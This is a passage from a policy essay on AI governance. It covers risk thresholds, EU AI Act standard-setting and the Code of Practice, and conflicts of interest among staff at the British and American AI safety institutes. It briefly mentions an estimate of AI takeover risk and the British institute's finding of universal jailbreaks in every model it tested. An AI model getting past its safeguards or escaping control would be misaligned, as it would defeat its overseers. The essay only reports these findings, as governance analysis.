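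Koessler and colleagues suggest setting a limit on risk and using it to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A regulator might decide that a model may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by no more than a stated amount. Analysts would trace how a model could contribute to an attack and look for the capability at which the increase would exceed the limit. That capability would then trigger stronger safeguards. Fixing the limit in advance would stop a company from seeing its results first and then deciding that the risk was acceptable, but it would also give the company a reason to produce low estimates. Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would let them inform decisions but not determine them.

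### The charge that technologists bypassed the public

Khlaaf and Myers West charge that technologists have taken over decisions about risk, and they base this charge on the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. He regarded giving experts the power to decide as a sign of autocracy. He also associated autocracy with treating the social cost of an accident as proportional to the expected harm, which makes the decision almost automatic. On that view, the example government that counted only expected deaths would be behaving like an autocracy, though I see no reason why voters couldn't choose that rule.

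Khlaaf and Myers West are right that no elected body has set acceptable levels of risk for AI. They also show how vague the substitutes are. Companies have promised, for instance, that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining catastrophe or giving a probability. But their account of nuclear power is too flattering. Starr went beyond measuring risk and recommended an upper limit for nuclear power, an annual risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 per person, by comparing it with the risks of routine living. In Britain, HSE published its levels more than thirty years after the first nuclear power station opened. Khlaaf and Myers West concede that agreeing on such levels can take years or decades, which is a long time for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

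They want new bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and judges to decide how safe is safe enough, including how many deaths society will accept. They also want separate levels of acceptable risk for particular uses, because a system safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. Separate levels suit the military systems they mainly write about, where a buyer can specify the task. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose model at release, when nobody knows all its future uses. A legislature could still set limits for a few of the worst outcomes and leave most other uses to the regulators of medicine, finance or transport.

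### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Critics of existential risk research often say that it distracts from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, researchers may be choosing the wrong harms to estimate before they calculate any probabilities.

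In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, balancing the samples for ideology and gender. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about existential risks from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

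The existential headlines had these effects, in points on each scale:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after correction for multiple tests.

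The headlines made people more worried about existential harm but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. In the second study, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which fits the critics' claim but just missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce this result, and participants in all of its groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

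This is good evidence against a large, direct effect on public concern. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards. Hoes made a cautious claim in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

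The experiments also cannot show what happens to agendas and budgets. A participant can rate every harm highly, but a safety institute with a hundred testers has to divide them among harms. The institute could move thirty testers from discrimination to biological weapons while public concern about discrimination stayed the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

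To test that argument, researchers would have to track the money, staff and parliamentary hearings devoted to each kind of harm over several years, and separate the effect of existential warnings from everything else that changed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests, for example, that ChatGPT prompted both the surge of investment in AI and the growing fear of it. Fear of extinction might also bring in new money, some of which could pay for work on other harms. The British government ended its institute's work on bias while turning the institute towards security, so existential warnings may not have crowded that work out.

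## How the European Union delegates AI rules to standards bodies and expert drafters

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but the EU's legislators haven't said how much risk is acceptable. The Act sets broad requirements, and private standards bodies are writing the details for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. For general-purpose models, which include advanced AI, a group of independent experts drafted a code of practice at the invitation of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

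### From the law to a technical clause

The EU has relied on standards bodies to fill in the detail of its product laws since 1985. In February 2026 the European Commission explained how this works for AI, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, pass a law with general requirements.
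2. The Commission requests standards. For the AI Act it sent the request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
3. A joint committee of the two, JTC 21, writes the drafts.
4. The national bodies open each draft to public comment, a stage known as the enquiry, and then normally vote on it.
5. The Commission reviews the finished standard. If it approves, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

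Once a harmonised standard is in place, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the matching part of the AI Act. Companies can comply in other ways, but they must then work out for themselves what the Act's general wording requires, so most will probably use the standards. For most high-risk systems, companies also assess their own compliance, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory.

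Setting standards to reduce risks to fundamental rights involves value choices. Article 9 of the Act says that the risk remaining after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable". The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that would help to minimise risks to safety and fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman pointed out in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that the two bodies would therefore have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

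JTC 21 responded in May 2026 by circulating a draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft sets out a process in which providers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work. According to a summary by DIN, Germany's standards body, providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard sets no acceptable levels.

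Suppose that, in tests, software for shortlisting job applicants picks 30 per cent of qualified men and 27 per cent of qualified women. One provider might allow a gap of at most two percentage points and keep the product off the market, while another might allow five and sell it. Both could probably satisfy this clause if they had written down their criteria in advance and followed the process. Discrimination law would still apply, but the standard would provide no grounds for rejecting either limit.

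In this clause the engineers declined to decide how much harm to people's rights is tolerable, though critics of standards bodies usually complain that engineers do make that decision. Arguably they shouldn't have chosen a number, but Parliament hadn't chosen one either, so the company selling the product decides. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every step a standard requires to detect and address bias, and "the harm may still be there".

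The committee did have to make one value choice itself, over the definition of risk. Many large companies wanted Europe to adopt an existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, which treats risk as risk to the organisation. The Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who worked on both the international and the European committees said the international definition would have let companies balance people's rights against profit. Nobody on the international committee had challenged it until the European committee considered it as a way of complying with a law. The Commission then ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management. This case shows how a technical definition can hide a political choice, but also that the safeguards worked. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness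 Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies, because European needs differed.

### Who writes and who votes

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the people on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to compile one by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whom other members' posts identified, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143:

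| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent of the list. The list is incomplete, since the Commission spoke of more than 200 experts, and the researchers couldn't confirm every claimed membership. The method may also overstate the business share, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise such work and civil servants don't, though the researchers saw no reason to expect a bias between groups.

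The European Commission cites a survey that JTC 21 began in March 2025, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey and the LinkedIn list could both be roughly right if some consultants described themselves as independents, because people from outside corporations make up 62 per cent of the list. Outsiders can't check this because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login.

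Individual experts on the committee try to reach consensus in working groups, but national delegations cast the votes, so headcounts also don't show how the committee makes decisions. Before voting, each national body consults its own "mirror committee". By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry fills more than half of France's mirror committee and civil society 4 per cent. In Britain, which still takes part despite leaving the EU, two of the mirror committee's 89 members come from civil society.

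A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries, all with the same line manager, raising their hands to voice similar opinions. A single anonymous account is weak evidence, but Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen employees of one company support each other from different delegations. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations. They had to present the position their national body had agreed, though a delegation leader can also influence that position.

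EU law gives four organisations a right to take part in standard-setting on behalf of small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers, but they have no vote. The trade union confederation receives about €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part. A participant from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones, and the four organisations have no automatic right to join the committees that wrote the international standards.

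Groups representing small firms and workers have some influence over the standards. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for the risk management standard, and trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. An officer in one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people there followed the work closely and at most five wrote text. With so few people drafting, a persistent outsider could change a clause, but a company that can pay someone to attend every meeting has a much better chance.

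### What the courts and the Commission can do

Standards bodies seemed largely beyond the reach of EU judges until 2016, when the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction*, an Irish dispute about defective building material, that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. The court stressed that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail and check the final drafts. Yet in January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards and could only decide whether to endorse them. When the Ombudsman asked how that fitted the ruling, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process but maintained that it may not interfere in the technical content while the committee is drafting.

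Seven Commission officials attend JTC 21 as observers without votes. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no documents showing who employed the experts, because the committee's platform records only which national body appointed them. The Commission, which oversees the drafters, therefore can't readily tell which of them work for the companies that will have to follow the rules.

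A second case concerned the right to read standards. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards. The Commission refused because the standards bodies held copyright and sold licences (ILPLab, 2025). In March 2024 the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, since they form part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as covering a standard only after its citation in the Official Journal, when it begins to have legal effect. Before that, readers still depend on the standards bodies for access. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) listed the draft risk management standard from €173.40, during a public enquiry that ended on 11 November.

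In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, observed in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had not decided whether the public may also see minutes and lists of participants. Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint had led to her inquiry, wanted the standards committees to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which cover conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committees of people they need. This is a reasonable objection to banning people with conflicts of interest, but it is much weaker against a rule that only requires them to disclose those conflicts.

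There are two further controls on the content of a standard:

- Formal objection. Once the Commission has cited a standard, Parliament or a member state can object that it doesn't fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.
- Common specifications. If the standards bodies deliver something inadequate, the Commission can write its own specifications instead. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if it found the finished standards deficient.

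Both controls leave the decision with the Commission. Parliament can start an objection but can't strike out a clause that it thinks too weak.

The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she said that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its reviews were meaningful. She also suggested ways for it to encourage more openness. The decision weakens the claim that nobody supervises the committee. But the Commission had not yet cited any AI Act standard when it answered her questions that February. Much of the evidence therefore concerned reviews of drafts, and nobody yet knows how often the Commission will reject a finished text.

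### The Code of Practice

For general-purpose models, the Act provides for a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance until harmonised standards exist. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting from autumn 2024. It appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions.

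That was a far more open process than the one in JTC 21, but the participants didn't have equal access. The chairs held separate workshops for the model developers, partly because only the developers know in detail how they test their models. Other participants could not attend, so they could not contradict what the developers told the chairs. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory accuses the largest technology companies of fighting to weaken the rules. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* quotes the report's finding that these companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process".

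The most contentious change came in the third draft, in March 2025. Earlier drafts had listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory with a highly capable model had to assess. The chairs moved discrimination to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. Civil society groups objected, as did several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act. They told the Commission that it was undemocratic to use a code of practice to narrow a text that legislators had agreed.

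These legislators had a strong case, because the Act's own definition of systemic risk covers serious harm to fundamental rights. Dropping such harms would have been a fairly plain case of displacement, with unelected drafters undoing a decision by Parliament. But the final Code, published in July 2025, didn't drop them altogether. It names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which ones their models pose. Companies are therefore largely left to make a hard judgement about rights themselves, as they are under the draft standard on risk management.

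The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. A developer can refuse to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, and try to show compliance by other means. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, notes that only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity and that the Commission had still not requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission instead recommends the Code as a comparable practical tool, so a document intended as a stopgap has become the main detailed guide to the EU's rules for advanced AI.

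### The charge of technocratic drift

Alrawi (2025) argues in *Regulating AI without the people* that these arrangements are part of Europe's "technocratic drift". He says citizens had little access to the consultations on the Act, while industry groups shaped its language and recast ethical concerns as technical ones. He proposes that governments be required to hold citizens' assemblies or similar forums before adopting national AI plans, and that an independent observatory study how AI affects people in different regions.

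Alrawi opens with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that helped it accuse innocent families of fraud. The scandal shows why people need protection from such systems, but it is weaker evidence for his main claim, because the authority was part of an elected government and no standards committee was involved.

In *From Technocracy to Democracy*, Unver accepts that the Act may make AI safer and more reliable, but he finds that harmonised standards and voluntary codes give the public few chances to take part or object. He also argues that experts settle questions such as acceptable risk and fairness trade-offs in undemocratic forums. The first criticism fits the evidence well, but the second is too simple for the risk management draft, in which the experts passed the question of acceptable risk on to others.

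Another objection is that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Galvagna (2023) made this argument before the Act was passed, in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation made a similar point to Corporate Europe Observatory, asking "how can you technically translate human rights into standards?" She also saw an advantage in standards, because a law that contained all the technical detail would be even more complex.

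### The defence that lawmakers chose this design

Defenders can answer that elected politicians set up the system and can still change it. Parliament and the Council knew what they were delegating, since the EU had used harmonised standards for almost forty years, though mainly for health and safety rather than fundamental rights. Two parliamentary committees set up a joint group in 2024 to monitor how the Act was working.

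The events of 2026 support this defence. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025, and then a second in August. The Commission proposed tying the start of the rules for high-risk systems to its own later decision that standards and other compliance tools were ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, Parliament and the Council both rejected this and insisted on fixed dates, so unfinished standards could not postpone the rules indefinitely. They also wrote two bans into the law themselves, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on those that generate sexual deepfakes. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July.

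But they did give the standards bodies more time. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, which were due to apply in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028. The missing standards were one of the official reasons for the delay, so a private committee's slow progress helped to postpone legal protections by sixteen months. The dispute over the international management standard alone had delayed the committee by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of causing delays deliberately but offered no proof. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments from the opposite side. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that legislators only gave themselves more time.

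The attempt to catch up may also reduce scrutiny. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced that some AI standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. The committee would then publish the standard first and address comments from the enquiry in the next version. CEN and CENELEC describe this as exceptional and temporary. Comments are one of the few ways a consumer group without a vote can influence a text, and under this procedure a company might already be following the standard before anyone acts on those comments.

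By late October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one of the standards the Commission requested, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026, when authorities gained the power to enforce them and the Commission could begin to fine developers of general-purpose models. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the European AI Board, where national governments coordinate, discussed enforcement priorities on 17 September. Enforcement has therefore begun for advanced models but not yet for most high-risk systems.

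Europe's arrangement does well on the first of the three questions that separate delegation from displacement, because elected bodies clearly granted the power. It does only moderately well on the second, because officials can read the drafts but neither they nor the public can easily find out whom the drafters work for. On the third, the Digital Omnibus shows that legislators can change the Act within a year, though normally only if the Commission proposes the change.

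Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission has proposed replacing the regulation that governs European standards bodies. Parliament could use the bill to make those bodies publish their minutes and the names of drafters' employers. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) had already asked for an independent check on whether new product laws delegate lawmaking to standards bodies, and for laws specific enough to leave those bodies little discretion. The request for specific laws is harder to meet because legislators would have to decide, for example, how much worse a recruitment system may treat qualified women than qualified men, and then defend the figure to voters.

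## Who staffs and funds the AI safety institutes

The senior staff of AI safety institutes are easier to trace than Europe's standards drafters because most are public employees with well-documented careers. Critics find that some came from AI companies or from charities that fund research on AI risk. They conclude that one small community supplies the experts and that its opinions now carry a government's authority.

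### Britain's recruits

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth took charge of the British government's AI taskforce in June 2023, the responsible department had one full-time researcher with experience of frontier models, by his own later account. That taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. These people led it in its first two years:

| Person | Role | Earlier work |
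|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investment |
| Oliver Ilott | First director | Civil service |
| Adam Beaumont | Director from 2025 | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | OpenAI |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Oxford University, Google DeepMind |

The directors came from government, and most of the senior scientists came from AI companies. Ministers chose Hogarth themselves. Most of the staff are civil servants. The law requires departments to choose civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, with some exceptions for short-term posts. Parliament does not vote on any of these appointments.

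The institute's staff fall under the general civil service rules on conflicts of interest. They must declare interests that bear on their work, and for up to two years after leaving, senior officials need approval to take a new job. Hogarth, who had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, agreed to special measures to manage his conflicts. These rules can cover shareholdings and job offers, but they can't do much about friendships or shared beliefs.

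Taxpayers fund the institute, though companies have helped pay for research it organises. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the backers. The institute also tests Anthropic's models, so the arrangement gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Anthropic could hardly use the grants to buy a good test result, though, because they go to outside researchers.

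### The American centre's directors

The US testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic policy aide to President Biden. Its first chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, came from the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to ANSI's *Advancing AI Initiatives, Secretary of Commerce Announces Key Executive Leadership* (2024). She later co-wrote the Council on Foreign Relations proposal for an AI regulator.

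The Commerce Secretary added five more leaders to the U.S. institute that April (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). They included a Stanford political scientist, a research director from the University of Southern California and a Commerce Department official (GovExec, 2024). Of the seven leaders, only Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, had worked for a leading AI company. The American institute began with far fewer company recruits among its leaders than the British one.

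Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office, and then took a job at Anthropic. During her year in charge, the institute had signed agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Nothing suggests that she favoured Anthropic, but a regulator's staff may well treat a company more gently if they hope to work there.

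In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but he was out within days. The department said it picked someone else while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork and training (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that he was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions.

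If the Post is right, the White House was not applying a general rule against company ties. Such a rule would have counted against Burns, who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano had also worked there, and he stayed on as an adviser.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a technical research non-profit, according to MeriTalk. He resigned in July after three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave no reason for the departure, but a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director.

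The department said in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Senate must confirm the head of NIST but not the head of the testing centre, so the administration could replace Burns without congressional approval.

### An adviser on OpenAI's board

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. From 2017 to 2021 he had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people want, and he then founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. When the foundation announced his appointment, it described him in the present tense as a senior technical adviser at the government's testing centre, so he did hold both roles, as reported, at least when he joined the board.

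Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano would be a director of both the charity and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also sits on the charity's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI.

A footnote to the announcement says that Christiano will recuse himself, as a government adviser, from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. A federal criminal statute already requires much of this by barring government employees from taking part in particular matters that affect the finances of an organisation they help to direct, unless they obtain a waiver. The recusal from all evaluations seems to go further than the statute, and it makes sense because a damaging report on Google's newest model could help OpenAI.

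Some conflicts of interest remain. Christiano could still advise the government on general testing methods, which will apply to OpenAI as well as other companies. He also knows a good deal about how government testers work. Federal law forbids him to disclose other companies' trade secrets, but he will still know what the testers look for when he advises OpenAI on safety.

Christiano's place on the board also has benefits, because a board overseeing a frontier developer needs someone who can tell whether the engineers' assurances make sense, and few people are better qualified. Still, the cleanest solution would have been for him to give up his government post when he joined the board. The government would have lost his advice, but it had already given up much of that because he could not advise on evaluations or OpenAI.

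### The charge that one network supplies the field

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico published the best-known version of this charge. He reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, which was largely financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and had once given OpenAI $30 million. Critics feared that the fellows would steer legislators to focus on the risk of human extinction and to favour rules that suited the leading companies.

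In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting another group of AI fellows in Congress. These fellows came through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. So Washington's outside help on AI did not all come from a single philanthropic network.

Both programmes filled a gap that Congress helped create in 1995 when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, whose specialists advised members on new technology. A funder that pays for many fellows can influence what legislators hear about. Congress could reduce that influence by hiring more of its own experts.

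In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that the activities of the wider AI safety community, from online forums to forecasting and prize competitions, reinforce one another. For example, a student might find the field through a forum, get careers advice from one of its organisations, enter a prize competition and then take a research job where their work is judged by people who entered the field the same way.

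A study of this kind can show how a community produces and spreads its ideas. It is less useful for showing who controls a government, because the researchers did not measure what share of official posts the community held or compare its members' decisions with other people's. People in a closely connected field can also be right. Epidemiologists train at a limited number of schools and read the same journals, and few people think this makes their estimates worthless. But they get regular feedback from real outbreaks, while people forecasting an AI catastrophe get much less.

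In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment to the US AI Safety Institute because they feared his links with effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity. The report relied on anonymous sources. The Commerce Department appointed him a few weeks later.

The network's position in Washington has since weakened. Burns apparently lost the directorship in 2026 because of a link with Anthropic, and Fall and Raman came from mainstream government science and engineering. The change has been smaller in London, where the institute now has a director from the intelligence services, but Leung became the prime minister's adviser on AI in 2025. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, still funds AI safety work.

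Politicians also take jobs with AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. The critics' worry about future employers therefore also applies to the elected officials who are supposed to supervise the experts.

### How other expert panels are chosen

The EU and the International AI Safety Report use more formal methods to choose their experts.

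The AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The panel can formally alert the Office if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk. The Commission picks up to 60 members from applicants and must consider expertise and the balance between countries and between men and women. Members must be independent of any AI provider and publish a declaration of interests. These rules are much stricter than those for the standards committee, where the Commission could not say who employed the drafters, but the Act's wording does not rule out people who once worked for AI providers.

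The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on advanced AI for governments. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. About 30 governments each nominate a member of its advisory panel, as do the EU, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The panel comments on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report have the final say over its content.

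Government nomination makes it harder for one research community to fill the panel with its friends. It also gives the panel some authorisation, though from ministers and officials rather than parliaments, and some of the nominating governments, including China's, did not win a competitive election. Government nomination would be a poor way to choose a regulator, because governments could pick people who would protect their countries' companies, but that risk is smaller for a report that has no power over anybody.

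### Does background produce bias?

The institutes hire from AI companies largely because few people have trained or tested a frontier model, and most of those who have did so at one of a few companies. Britain's institute advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far below what the leading companies can pay. The American centre has had to compete with a budget of $10 million a year. If the institutes refused to hire anyone from the industry, they would have fewer conflicts of interest, but companies could mislead them much more easily.

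Experience at a company could make a tester too trusting. It could also make a tester tougher, since former employees know where products tend to fail and which excuses engineers make. Research on other agencies has found effects in both directions, though it mostly concerns officials' future employers:

- Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied American patent examiners in 2018. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and much of this leniency extended to other likely employers.
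- Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2015. Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the agency had generally pursued cases more aggressively. A lawyer can advertise skill by winning hard cases.

The prospect of a job at an AI company could make testers more rigorous or more lenient. Finding a serious flaw makes a tester more attractive to companies that want such flaws found, but delaying a profitable release may not.

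Christiano's public statements do not sound protective of his former employer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year, and said the number expressed his belief and did not come from a model. By mid-November he thought the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also said companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

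These statements are evidence against the idea that a career in the industry makes people loyal to it, but not against the other charge, that the field's members share a view of which dangers matter most. Christiano's main worry is loss of control, which is also the central worry of the community that Ahmed and colleagues studied. He could be honest and correct and still give less thought to discrimination or surveillance than someone from a civil rights organisation would.

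To reduce that second kind of bias, an institute can hire people from other fields, or ministers can set its priorities. The British government set priorities when it narrowed its institute's scope, but it removed the subjects that critics of the network had wanted to keep.

### What would show capture

Regulatory capture is a claim about decisions, so the evidence for it would have to come from decisions. It could include:

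- drafts in which testers weakened a finding after a company objected, without new evidence;
- records showing that an official worked on a former employer's model despite a promise to stay away;
- a pattern of milder findings about companies that had employed the testers or later hired them;
- tests that an institute dropped after a company complained about the results.

Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or mute the American centre's findings to please the technology industry, but they did not identify a finding that anyone had changed. No evidence of such changes at the AI safety institutes has become public. That is only weak reassurance, because the institutes don't publish their drafts and the American centre has stopped publishing its research.

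The British institute's senior scientists had worked for some of the companies whose models it tested, but the public evidence mostly suggests that it does not go easy on them. By the end of 2025, it had found "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards, in every system it had tested. However, a company may not mind a finding that applies equally to all its rivals. A better test would be whether the institute reports that one company's model is clearly worse than the others.

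Even with complete records, it might take a long time to learn whether testers' ties to a company affect their findings. Suppose testers with ties report a serious flaw in 6 of 20 evaluations, while testers without ties report one in 9 of 20. A gap that size could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were 30 and 45 per cent, researchers would need about 160 evaluations in each group for a four in five chance of detecting the difference. The institutes have not tested nearly that many frontier models. It would be more practical to give both groups the same test results without the company's name, then see whether the former employees judge them more kindly when the name is put back.

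Researchers would also have to separate the effect of testers' careers from the effect of the orders they receive. When the American centre lost the word "safety" from its name in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", as Mitchell reports. That September, the centre published a highly critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may well have been right, but Lutnick had given the centre the task of promoting an industry it also tests. Congress ended that combination of roles for nuclear power in 1974. A director with no ties to any AI company would have faced the same conflict.

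## What powers the safety institutes have and who scrutinises them

Neither the British institute nor the American centre can decide which models go on sale, which limits the damage a biased tester could do. They also cannot make a company hand over a model for testing, and instead work by agreement with developers. Officials set up both bodies without legislation.

### Britain's missing statute

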